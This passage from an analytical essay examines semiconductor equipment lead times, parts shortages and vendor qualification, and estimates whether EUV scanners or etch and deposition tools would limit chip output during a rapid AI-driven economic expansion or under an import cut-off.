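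Early orders can also prompt more early orders, as Huxiu points out, because each large customer that books ahead lengthens the wait for the others. In July, Samsung and SK Hynix were considering ordering early, according to *Samsung, SK Hynix race to secure chipmaking tools* (Chen, 2026). Applied Materials says its largest customers now give it forecasts for the next eight quarters, which Arcuri had not heard of in almost 30 years of following the industry.

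The order backlogs of two Korean toolmakers are close to the six to eight months that ETNews reported for its unnamed Korean supplier. Wonik IPS, which sells deposition tools and display equipment, delivered about 563 billion won of equipment in the first half of 2026 and had 635 billion won of orders left at the end of June, or almost seven months' work at the same pace. TES, which makes deposition and dry-cleaning tools, delivered 221 billion won and had 207 billion won left, or between five and six months' work. An analyst at NH Investment & Securities expects Wonik IPS's deliveries to pick up only as new fabs open in 2027, so some of its customers may have ordered tools they do not yet have room for.

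Missed delivery dates are better evidence of a shortage than long queues. Doug Bettinger, Lam's finance chief, said its $8.6 billion forecast for the December quarter would have been "a bit higher" without supply constraints, and that the affected shipments would move into the March quarter. An analyst estimated the delayed shipments at $300 million to $400 million, which Bettinger would not confirm. If the estimate is right, they equal about 4% of the quarter's forecast revenue, or roughly four days' output.

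That is tiny compared with the six-month increase in the wait. If Lam is typical, most of the longer wait reflects delivery dates that toolmaker and customer agreed in advance. Some customers presumably accepted later dates than they wanted, so the small slippage understates the shortage. Even so, the small slippage makes it unlikely that half of all tools are arriving months late.

Orders are probably firmer than in earlier booms. Applied's contracts now include charges for cancelling or rushing an order, and ASML asks for down payments that Dassen described as "enough to hurt" if a customer withdraws. These terms discourage chipmakers from placing the same order with several suppliers but don't stop them from ordering sooner than necessary.

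Earlier orders help toolmakers expand. In *Applied Materials strives to cooperate with chipmakers to shorten equipment lead time*, Nam (2026) reports that Applied's head in Korea, Park Gwang-sun, considers forecasting long-term demand with customers one of the company's most important roles. A toolmaker that knows what it will sell in two years can hire staff and book parts before it needs them. ASML needs this notice more than an etch toolmaker does, because each scanner takes far longer to build.

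### The view that parts are the limit

Some people think the real constraint is the supply of parts, whether the tool is a scanner or an etcher. They argue that a toolmaker with enough parts can build more machines of almost any complexity, but that parts makers are slow and unwilling to expand. Huxiu, which makes the most complete version of this argument, says toolmakers have the money and the will to grow, but parts makers need two to three years to add capacity and have been wary of doing so since a slump around 2023.

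ETNews' *반도체 장비 부품 납기 2배로…최대 40개월도 걸려* (2026) reports that a Korean maker of deposition tools now waits ten months for parts that used to arrive in four. If assembling and testing a tool takes another two months, delivery would have gone from six months to 12, the same change that Ijiwei reports for deposition tools. The wait for parts could therefore explain the whole increase, as could early ordering.

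The longest wait in the ETNews article is 40 months, for one Japanese part bought by a maker of laser processing tools. The buyer offered to pay extra for faster delivery, but the supplier said its capacity was too limited. The case concerns one part for a specialised class of tool, though it has circulated as a sign of the state of the whole industry. The wait for imported radio-frequency power supplies, which TrendForce puts at up to 24 months, matters much more for etch because these units power the plasma.

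Long waits for chips are delaying the machines that test and inspect chips. Huxiu reports that waits for FPGAs, reprogrammable chips used in this equipment, rose from eight to ten weeks to as long as 52. One Korean company with a Samsung contract worth more than 10 billion won had to postpone delivery by three months because parts were late.

Restocking makes demand for parts rise faster than demand for tools. Suppose a company builds 100 tools a month and holds two months of parts. It then raises output to 130 a month and increases its stock to three months of parts over a year. It has to buy 1,750 sets of parts that year, compared with 1,200 the year before, so a 30% rise in tools becomes a 46% rise in parts. The next year it needs only 1,560 sets, and the parts maker's sales fall by 11% although its customer still builds 130 tools a month. A parts maker that has seen this happen would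 be wary of building a factory to meet the peak.

Lam's accounts suggest that restocking does not fully explain the growth in demand on its suppliers. Its $4.6 billion inventory was turning over faster than at almost any time in seven years, so Lam was using parts quickly rather than stockpiling them. Yet its chief executive, Tim Archer, said that some of its suppliers faced demand growing faster than Lam's own business. Their other customers may be restocking, or growing faster than Lam.

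Archer also said that the constraints were "nothing like" the Covid shortages and that Lam would catch up "very shortly". He has an interest in saying so, but the comparison with 2022 supports him. That year, TrendForce put delivery times for chipmaking tools at 18 to 30 months, according to Evertiq's *Material shortages impede semiconductor equipment lead time*. The Asia Business Daily's *Semiconductor Equipment Shortage to Continue for a While* reported that toolmakers could not find suitable substitutes for scarce parts and that suppliers were reluctant to invest. Having many toolmakers did not prevent that shortage. It ended soon before the slump that made parts makers so cautious today.

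Estimates also differ on how long parts makers need to expand. iXBT, citing ETNews, gives 12 to 18 months to start a new production line, about half of Huxiu's figure. Adding a line to an existing factory is quicker than building a new factory, which might explain the difference. CNews, another Russian technology site, reports that Japanese suppliers are the most sceptical about expanding. Financial News' *The Supercycle Will Last a Long Time* (2026) reports that some Korean companies have begun to invest. Its example, ISC, is spending 35 billion won (about $23 million), but ISC makes test sockets, so its investment will not ease a shortage of valves.

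A shared supplier can hold up several toolmakers at once, but the view that parts limit expansion is weaker for 2026 as a whole, because Lam's revenue from new systems could not have grown by 60% if the supply of parts had been fixed. Parts makers seem to be slowing growth without stopping it. Small companies with less buying power than Lam probably suffer more, which would fit the long waits at the Korean firms.

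On this evidence, ASML's position is unusual because it has a more complex machine and only one optics supplier, yet says its supply chain can keep up. It has been planning its expansion since the Covid boom. Process toolmakers reported less serious shortfalls than ASML did, but they blame those shortfalls on other companies' factories, which they can influence only with money and forecasts. Archer said Lam was working to expand its suppliers' capacity and would consider investing in them.

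### Whether a fab can switch vendors

If an etcher has a 12-month wait, waiting for it is usually quicker than switching to a rival's. Waits have lengthened at all five large toolmakers, and the fab already has a tool of record, the one qualified for production, at each step. Qualifying a replacement at the leading edge takes 18 to 24 months, or about 14 if the fab accepts the risks of overlapping its trials.

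Switching could pay when the new supplier has a much shorter queue, and AMEC reportedly does. Rißka relays a report that it offers high-quality tools with a delivery time of nine months, and suggests that CXMT, YMTC and SMIC would be the first to take advantage. The gain depends on whether the fab has already approved the tool:

| Chinese fab's choice | Months until a tool can be in production |
|---|---|
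| Wait for a foreign tool of record | 18–24 |
| Order an AMEC tool it has already approved | 9 |
| Qualify an AMEC tool for about a year, then order | About 21 |

A fab that has already approved AMEC's tool for the step would save nine to 15 months. A fab that still has to qualify the tool would save no time on average, though it might save some by ordering production tools before the trial ends. The table leaves out installation, which takes a similar time for either tool.

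The nine-month figure does not show that AMEC can expand faster than Lam. Rißka's source gives no details of which tools the figure covers, and AMEC may have a short queue because few fabs outside China buy from it. If AMEC uses imported power supplies with a 24-month wait, it must have stocked up on them or found another source. *China's chip equipment makers ramp up expansion* (Chen, 2026) reports that leading Chinese toolmakers are expanding by buying other companies and raising money. An acquisition gives the buyer more products and staff but doesn't by itself increase the number of tools the industry makes.

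TSMC can't easily use AMEC's shorter queue because TSMC's newest lines reportedly exclude Chinese equipment. It could realistically switch only to other established makers, such as from Lam to Tokyo Electron. If both companies are waiting for the same power supplies, moving an order from one to the other changes who gets a tool but not the total number of tools.

A boom is also a bad time to test unfamiliar tools. Bettinger told a UBS conference that the chip industry was using about 100% of its capacity, according to MarketBeat's *Lam Research Sees Advanced Packaging Growth Above 70%*. At full capacity, every wafer used in a trial replaces one the fab could have sold, and the engineers who would run the trial are busy installing tools. Archer said at the same event that customers cared most about speed, including how quickly they reach good yields, which favours machines they already know.

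Switching is more practical when a fab plans for it. A chipmaker can test two suppliers' tools while it is still developing a process, before either becomes the tool of record, and then order from whichever has capacity. It can also use a long shortage to qualify a second supplier for later years. A fab that began qualifying a second etcher at the end of 2026 would finish by the end of 2028 at the latest. Even with a 12-month wait, it could have production units by the end of 2029, the year for which toolmakers are now starting to discuss orders.

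## Which equipment would bind in an AI-driven takeoff

Scanners had the longest queues in 2026. A takeoff would raise demand much faster than that year's boom did, for an unknown number of years, so a different tool could become the limit. Working out which one requires a formula for output.

### The formula

A group of tools can give a certain number of wafers an hour one pass each. Dividing that by the number of passes each wafer needs gives the number of finished wafers the group can support, and a fab can finish only as many as its weakest group allows:

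Wafers finished per hour = the smallest value, over all tool groups, of N × r × u / p

N is the number of tools installed, r is the number of wafers each tool processes per hour, u is the share of the time each tool runs, and p is the number of passes per wafer.

The fab in the earlier examples has seven EUV scanners, each running at 220 wafers an hour without a break, and 1,800 process chambers, each running at 12. If each wafer needs 20 EUV passes and 300 process steps, the scanners can support about 56,000 wafers a month and the chambers about 53,000. The chambers bind, so an eighth scanner would not raise output. In a real fab, those 300 steps are divided among dozens of separate tool groups, any of which could be the bottleneck.

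Deliveries affect output only by adding to N, the number of machines in use, so a toolmaker's growth rate can be a misleading guide to capacity growth. ASML plans to build about 30% more scanners each year, but they join a large fleet that grows more slowly. If about 300 scanners were in use at the start of 2026 and ASML adds 65, 85 and 110 over three years, the fleet grows by 22% to 24% a year. Scanner capacity would grow 30% a year only if the average scanner also became about 6% faster each year.

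### When the limit moves

Suppose scanner capacity grows 30% a year, starting from 100. The table compares it with two possible paths for process tools, one that starts with spare capacity but grows slowly and one that starts with too little but grows quickly.

| Year | Scanners, growing 30% | Process tools, growing 20% | Process tools, growing 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 120 | 90 |
| 1 | 130 | 144 | 126 |
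| 2 | 169 | 173 | 176 |
| 3 | 220 | 207 | 247 |

On the slow path, scanners limit output for a little over two years, and then process tools do. On the fast path, process tools limit output for about 17 months, and then scanners do. In both cases, the tool that limits output in year 1 is not the one that limits it in year 3. Which tool binds therefore depends on each group's initial spare capacity and the length of the surge, as well as on which machine is easier to build.

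### How Patel gets 200 gigawatts

The best-known estimate of a scanner limit comes from Patel's March 2026 interview. He says a gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin chips needs about 55,000 wafers at 3 nanometres, 6,000 at 5 nanometres and 170,000 for memory. Each 3-nanometre wafer has about 70 lithography layers, 20 of them EUV, so those wafers alone take 1.1 million EUV passes. He puts the total at about 2 million, which leaves roughly five EUV passes for each memory wafer.

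He then assumes that a scanner handles 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time, which gives about 590,000 passes a year. Two million passes would keep 3.4 scanners busy for a year, which he rounds up to 3.5. He puts the fleet at 250 to 300 scanners and expects ASML to add 70 in 2026, 80 in 2027 and 100 a year by 2030. That comes to about 700 by the end of the decade, enough to make 200 gigawatts of AI chips a year if they were used for nothing else.

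Patel's sums are right, but the answer depends heavily on his figure of 75 wafers an hour, for which he gives no source. ASML rates its latest standard scanner at 220. At that speed a gigawatt would need only about 1.2 scanners, and the same fleet could support almost 600 gigawatts a year. The average speed in a fab is certainly lower than the rating, because older scanners are slower and fabs often use more light than the rating assumes. Semiconductor Engineering quotes the lithographer Harry Levinson as saying that smaller features need more photons to reduce random errors. The extra light lengthens each exposure. Patel's figure is plausible for a mixed fleet printing difficult layers, but it could easily be too low by half.

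He also counts all 700 scanners as running throughout 2030, although the last 100 would arrive during that year. Two hundred gigawatts is therefore the rate the world would reach by the start of 2031.

A gigawatt can also support more computing as chip designs improve, so a limit on gigawatts would still allow computing power to grow. Patel puts a Rubin chip at about 5,000 teraflops, a measure of arithmetic speed, compared with 1,000 to 2,000 for the previous generation.

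### The estimate with ASML's newer plan

ASML now plans to expand faster than Patel assumed. The calculations below still use his ratio of three and a half scanners per gigawatt and his assumption that every scanner serves AI.

| Fleet | Scanners | Gigawatts a year |
|---|---|---|
| Patel, end of 2030 | 700 | 200 |
| End of 2028: 300 now, plus 65, 85 and 110 | 560 | 160 |
| The same, starting from 250 | 510 | 146 |
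| The same as the second row, with a dozen extra in 2028 | 572 | 163 |
| End of 2030, if output stays at 110 a year | 780 | 223 |
| End of 2030, if output keeps growing 30% a year | 889 | 254 |

The dozen extra scanners that ASML is considering would add only about 3 gigawatts a year, and faster scanners would add much more. Teun van Gogh, who runs ASML's standard EUV line, told Reuters that each machine could process about 330 wafers an hour by 2030, according to Evertiq's *ASML unveils EUV light source upgrade to boost chip output* (2026). The gain depends on the 1,000-watt light source, and heise online's *EUV Lithography* also gives 2030 as the date for mass production. If half of a 560-scanner fleet ran 50% faster, the limit would rise from 160 to 200 gigawatts a year, the same increase as from 140 new scanners.

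van Gerven (2026), in *ASML hits 1,000 W in EUV source proof of concept*, reports that ASML projects an eventual 400 to 500 wafers an hour. A takeoff before 2030 would mostly have to rely on slower machines. A later one could start with a much more productive fleet than Patel's estimate assumes.

The assumption that every scanner serves AI has the opposite effect and makes the estimate too high. Epoch AI's *AI chip supply chain constraints* estimates that the world produced 3.2 to 3.5 million advanced logic wafers in 2025, and that the four largest designers of AI chips used only about 12% of them. Even at 20 EUV passes per wafer, the full 3.2 to 3.5 million would have kept fewer than 120 scanners busy at Patel's speed, less than half of his fleet. The others were presumably making memory, developing new processes, waiting for work or still being installed. Some of those scanners will never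 make AI chips, so 160 gigawatts is an upper limit.

Each extra gigawatt also needs process tools. At the 300 five-minute steps per wafer assumed earlier, the 231,000 wafers in Patel's gigawatt would occupy about 730 chambers for a year. The 110 scanners planned for 2028 would support about 31 more gigawatts, which would need some 23,000 chambers, or 5,800 tools with four chambers each. If toolmakers delivered half of those tools, half of the new scanners would stand idle. The step count is a guess, and memory wafers may need fewer steps. But memory makes up about three-quarters of the wafers in Patel's gigawatt and uses far more process steps for each EUV pass than logic does, so a build-out weighted towards memory would run short of etch and deposition tools sooner than his figures for logic suggest.

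### Trading scanner passes for process steps

Multiple patterning makes the two classes of tool partly interchangeable, and the rate of exchange depends on how a fab does it.

The simplest form of double patterning is to print and etch half of the lines, then print and etch the other half between them. Self-aligned double patterning is more accurate. The fab prints one set of lines in a temporary film, coats them evenly, and etches the coating away everywhere except on the sides of the lines. Removing the original lines leaves two thin walls where there was one line. After another exposure marks where to cut the walls, they serve as the mask for the final etch. Repeating the coating step turns each wall into two, which makes quadruple patterning.

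Counting each film and each etch as one pass gives a rough minimum for each route. Real recipes vary, and the count leaves out resist coating, cleaning and measurement.

| Route for one layer | Exposures | Films | Etches |
|---|---|---|---|
| One EUV exposure | 1 EUV | 1 | 2 |
| Two EUV exposures | 2 EUV | 1 | 3 |
| One EUV exposure and pattern shaping | 1 EUV | 1 | 2, plus 1 shaping pass |
| Two DUV exposures, each etched | 2 DUV | 1 | 3 |
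| Self-aligned double patterning | 2 DUV | 2 | 5 |
| Self-aligned quadruple patterning | 3 DUV | 4 | 9 |

Double patterning reduces a DUV scanner's smallest feature from about 43 nanometres to about 21, and quadruple patterning reduces it to about 11, close to a standard EUV scanner's 12. Replacing the finest EUV layers therefore requires quadruple patterning, the most expensive route in the table.

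Suppose a fab short of EUV scanners moves five of a 3-nanometre wafer's 20 EUV layers to DUV quadruple patterning. Each wafer then needs 15 EUV passes, so the same scanners can handle a third more wafers. But each wafer also needs 15 more films and 35 more etches, which raises its process steps from 300 to 350. Processing a third more wafers therefore takes 56% more process capacity. It also takes 73% more DUV capacity, because DUV exposures rise from 50 to 65 per wafer, and most of the best DUV scanners come from ASML too. If each of the 60 extra passes ruined one chip in 1,000, the gain in working chips would shrink from a third to about a quarter.

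A shortage of EUV scanners would increase demand for etch and deposition tools, because fabs would use multiple patterning on more layers. They would keep doing so until those tools ran short as well, or until the extra cost and lost yield outweighed the extra chips. Plentiful scanners would reduce that demand, since moving a layer from quadruple patterning to EUV removes about ten etch and deposition passes.

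Pattern shaping, which uses an angled plasma beam to stretch printed features in one direction, is a cheaper substitute. Applied Materials introduced a tool for it in 2023. Shaping can replace the second exposure on layers that need one only because the ends of two lines are too far apart. If five of the 20 EUV passes were second exposures of this kind, shaping would save as many scanner passes as the quadruple patterning did, and would require five shaping passes. The benefit is smaller if few layers qualify, and only the chipmakers know how many do.

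Levinson told Semiconductor Engineering that leading fabs still use DUV for less critical logic layers and, with multiple patterning, for some of the fine ones. Fabs have therefore already made the easiest substitutions of DUV for EUV.

A chipmaker could go further and make whole chips on older processes that need no EUV. Patel doubts that this would work on a large scale, and he is probably right that 7-nanometre chips would stay well behind. But his comparison of Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips doesn't show how far behind. Their performance differs by about 20 times on some models, but Patel says both use the same class of manufacturing process, so the gap is due to chip design and networking. Designers could carry some of those improvements back to 7 nanometres, and Huawei has already put two chips in one package to make up for its older process.

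### A surge of one to three years

In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill of the research group Forethought distinguished three feedback loops, in which AI systems could improve their own software, improve chip technology, or help to produce more chips. The third loop is the slowest because it runs through fabs and toolmakers, so a takeoff lasting a year or two would depend almost entirely on the first two.

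The number of tools could hardly change in the first year, but chipmakers could get more output from the tools they already had. Running 365 scanners 10% faster would add as much capacity as about 36 new machines, more than half of ASML's planned output for 2026. Fabs could also get more from process tools by postponing maintenance, at some risk to yield.

Chipmakers could also give AI a larger share of their existing output. Epoch AI put AI's share of advanced logic production at 12% in 2025, and raising that to half would mean about four times as many AI chips. Patel thinks little more capacity can be shifted from phones and PCs, because Nvidia is already the largest customer of both TSMC and the memory maker SK Hynix. The two views may be compatible, because Epoch AI's figure covers all 3- to 5-nanometre production, whereas Nvidia was moving its newest chips to 3 nanometres, where capacity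 was tightest. The capacity that could still be shifted to AI was probably large in 2025 and is shrinking each year.

Neither scanners nor etchers limited AI chip production in 2025. According to Epoch AI, the four designers used more than 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory and of CoWoS, TSMC's method of packaging processors and memory together. CoWoS capacity grew nearly fivefold, from about 14,500 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to about 70,000 at the end of 2025. Fab capacity could not grow that fast, because packaging started from a small base and needs coarser patterns than the chips do. Still, the CoWoS expansion is the clearest recent case of equipment supply responding quickly to AI demand, and it relied on established makers supplying more units.

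Over one to three years, only existing makers could add to supply, because a new maker would still be qualifying its first tool when the surge ended. In the first year, the limit would probably be memory, packaging or clean rooms. By the third year, it would depend on orders already placed. ASML expects to fall short of demand in 2027 and 2028, so scanners are the most likely limit on leading-edge logic by then. A fab that replaced many EUV steps with extra etch and deposition could find process tools just as scarce.

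### A build-out of three to ten years

Over a longer period, toolmakers can build new factories, and the limit becomes how quickly they are willing and able to grow. If ASML increased its output by 30% every year until 2035, it would deliver about 690 scanners that year and the fleet would reach about 3,100, ten times today's. In this case, scanner supply would limit how fast chipmaking expands more than how large it could become.

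Some forecasts of a fully automated economy imply a much faster pace. Binder (2026) calculates from data on US industry, in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, that an economy run by AI systems and robots could double its output about every year. To double a fleet of 560 scanners in 2029, ASML would have to build 560 in one year, five times its 2028 plan.

*The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1* takes government tables that list what each of 398 industries buys from the others, adds the equipment each one needs, and finds the fastest rate at which the whole system could reproduce itself. With existing technology at emergency levels of use, that rate is 79% a year, compounded continuously, or a doubling in about ten and a half months. The paper then allows for delays by treating money tied up in unfinished projects as a cost. Forethought and Epoch AI have published estimates of about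 the same size. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 3* adds cheaper, shorter-lived equipment and older production methods and gets a doubling time of four to eight months, though delays matter more at that speed.

Commenters on the first post objected that leading-edge chips could hold back the rest. One thought EUV would be hard to scale quickly, but chips on older processes would not. The author replied that chipmaking is a small part of the physical capital an economy needs, and that a sector can make up for long lead times by producing more. He also accepted that the model might miss a bottleneck inside a larger industry.

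The objection is strong for scanners. Patel puts the scanners for a gigawatt at $1.2 billion, against $50 billion for the data centre, yet the data centre still has to wait for them. The reply about lead times is sound in principle but requires great foresight from buyers. If an economy doubles every year and a tool takes two years from order to finished chips, buyers have to order for an economy four times as large as today's. Parts makers still wary after the last slump would be unlikely to build for that.

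The amount of computing an automated economy needs matters just as much. The first post assumes that a server with eight processors can replace about 130 workers and draws about 12 kilowatts. Replacing 3.5 billion workers, roughly the world's labour force, would then take about 320 gigawatts, or two years' output at the 160-gigawatt ceiling. If replacing each worker took ten times as much computing, the total would be 20 years' output. The post's source for the brain's computing power gives a range of four orders of magnitude, so scanners could be anything from a brief constraint to the main limit on growth.

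Existing makers would still provide most of the supply over these years, but new makers would begin to matter. A capable newcomer could have an etch or deposition tool in production within five years, and a company that already sells such tools could be quicker. No second maker of EUV scanners is likely to reach volume production before the early 2030s. In a long build-out, new makers would therefore add to the supply of process tools but not scanners, so scanners, and the mirrors inside them, are the most likely limit. The main exception would be a part such as the high-end vacuum valve, if its maker expanded more slowly than Zeiss.

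### When AI does much of the engineering

If AI systems could do most of a toolmaker's engineering, a shortage of experts would no longer hold back design. *Transforming Computational Lithography with AC and AI* (2026) describes one job where this is already happening. Before a fab can print a pattern, engineers must simulate how light and resist will distort it and change the mask to compensate. The paper calls this the largest computing workload in chipmaking and uses AI and faster processors to shorten it. AI might also speed up fault diagnosis, the training of field engineers and the search for etch recipes.

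A wafer still has to go through every step. *Between Spark and Silicon* (Wang, 2026) points out that computing a mask faster does not process wafers faster, and warns that AI can produce candidate designs faster than anyone can test them. Wang is writing about chip design, but the problem would be worse for an etch recipe, because every serious test uses up wafers and tool time.

Half of the newcomer's three-year timeline is development and laboratory work. If AI cut that from 18 months to six, the whole project would take two years. AI could do much less to shorten the other 18 months, which are spent on installation, trials and waiting for wafers.

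AI labour might help scanner makers more than makers of process tools. Much of an etch toolmaker's advantage comes from experience with production wafers, which accumulates only as fast as the wafers are finished. If Patel is right, scanners depend more on the few specialists at Zeiss, whose mirror-making he describes as almost artisanal. He counts about 18 mirrors in each scanner, presumably including those that shape the light before it reaches the reticle, so 110 scanners a year need fewer than 2,000 mirrors. Outsiders can't tell whether mirror output is limited more by skilled people or by machine time. AI could relieve a shortage of people who can plan the polishing and interpret the measurements. But if the limit is the time each mirror spends being coated, polished and measured, ASML's suppliers need more machines, and AI helps only by designing them sooner.

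Parts factories would probably still be slow to build in either case. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* describes the same problem for robots, whose output cannot grow much faster than its present trend until new factories open. Most robot components are not scarce, but one precision part, the reducer that slows a motor's rotation, limits humanoid robots to about 500,000 a year. That is around 30 times current production, so a precision part can be the tightest constraint and still allow a large increase in output. Robots working around the clock might build a parts factory in less than the two to three years it takes today. The post on automated growth assumes three to six months for ordinary factories and cites Tesla's Shanghai plant, which took 168 days. A fab or an optics workshop would probably take longer because it needs far cleaner air and steadier floors.

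All three kinds of duplication would matter in an AI-driven takeoff, because AI could help ASML build more units, new makers design adequate tools, and established makers keep up with the leading edge. The limit would be the slowest physical process that could not run in parallel. Testing on wafers is a strong candidate for new designs, as is making mirrors and precision parts for existing ones.

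### A country cut off from foreign tools

The formula gives a different result for a country that cannot import tools. Patel says all of China's 7- and 14-nanometre production uses ASML's DUV scanners. If imports and servicing stopped, the number of foreign scanners would be fixed, and they would run less of the time as parts wore out. Without EUV, p is also higher, because every fine layer takes several exposures. The country could not add more foreign tools of any kind, so output would depend on whether domestic makers could supply adequate tools for every step.

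Patel thinks China could be making about 100 DUV scanners a year by 2030, though he calls this "a shot in the dark". If each scanner handled 100 wafers an hour and ran 60% of the time, and each 7-nanometre wafer needed 30 passes, each year's new scanners would add capacity for about 1.75 million wafers a year. That is around half of what the world produced at 3 to 5 nanometres in 2025, so slow scanners could support a large industry at an older node. To make 100 scanners a year, China would have to expand output about twentyfold from the five machines that its main DUV project reportedly planned for 2026.

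If a country cut off from foreign tools had enough scanners, process tools would then limit its output, and multiple patterning would make this happen sooner. Quadruple patterning depends on even spacer films, usually grown by atomic layer deposition (ALD), and each extra step needs inspection. ALD and inspection tools are both among China's weakest tool classes, so a cut-off country could lose output because it had too few that worked well enough.

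A country cut off from foreign chipmaking tools would have less help from AI, because AI systems that do engineering run on the chips it is short of. Patel expects Chinese laboratories to fall further behind in computing power if AI progress is fast, and thinks China could overtake the West in chip production if progress is slow. In a takeoff of one to three years, a cut-off country would have only the tools it already had and whatever spare parts it had stockpiled. Over ten years, its own toolmakers would have time to improve, and the weakest type of domestic tool would limit how many chips it could make.
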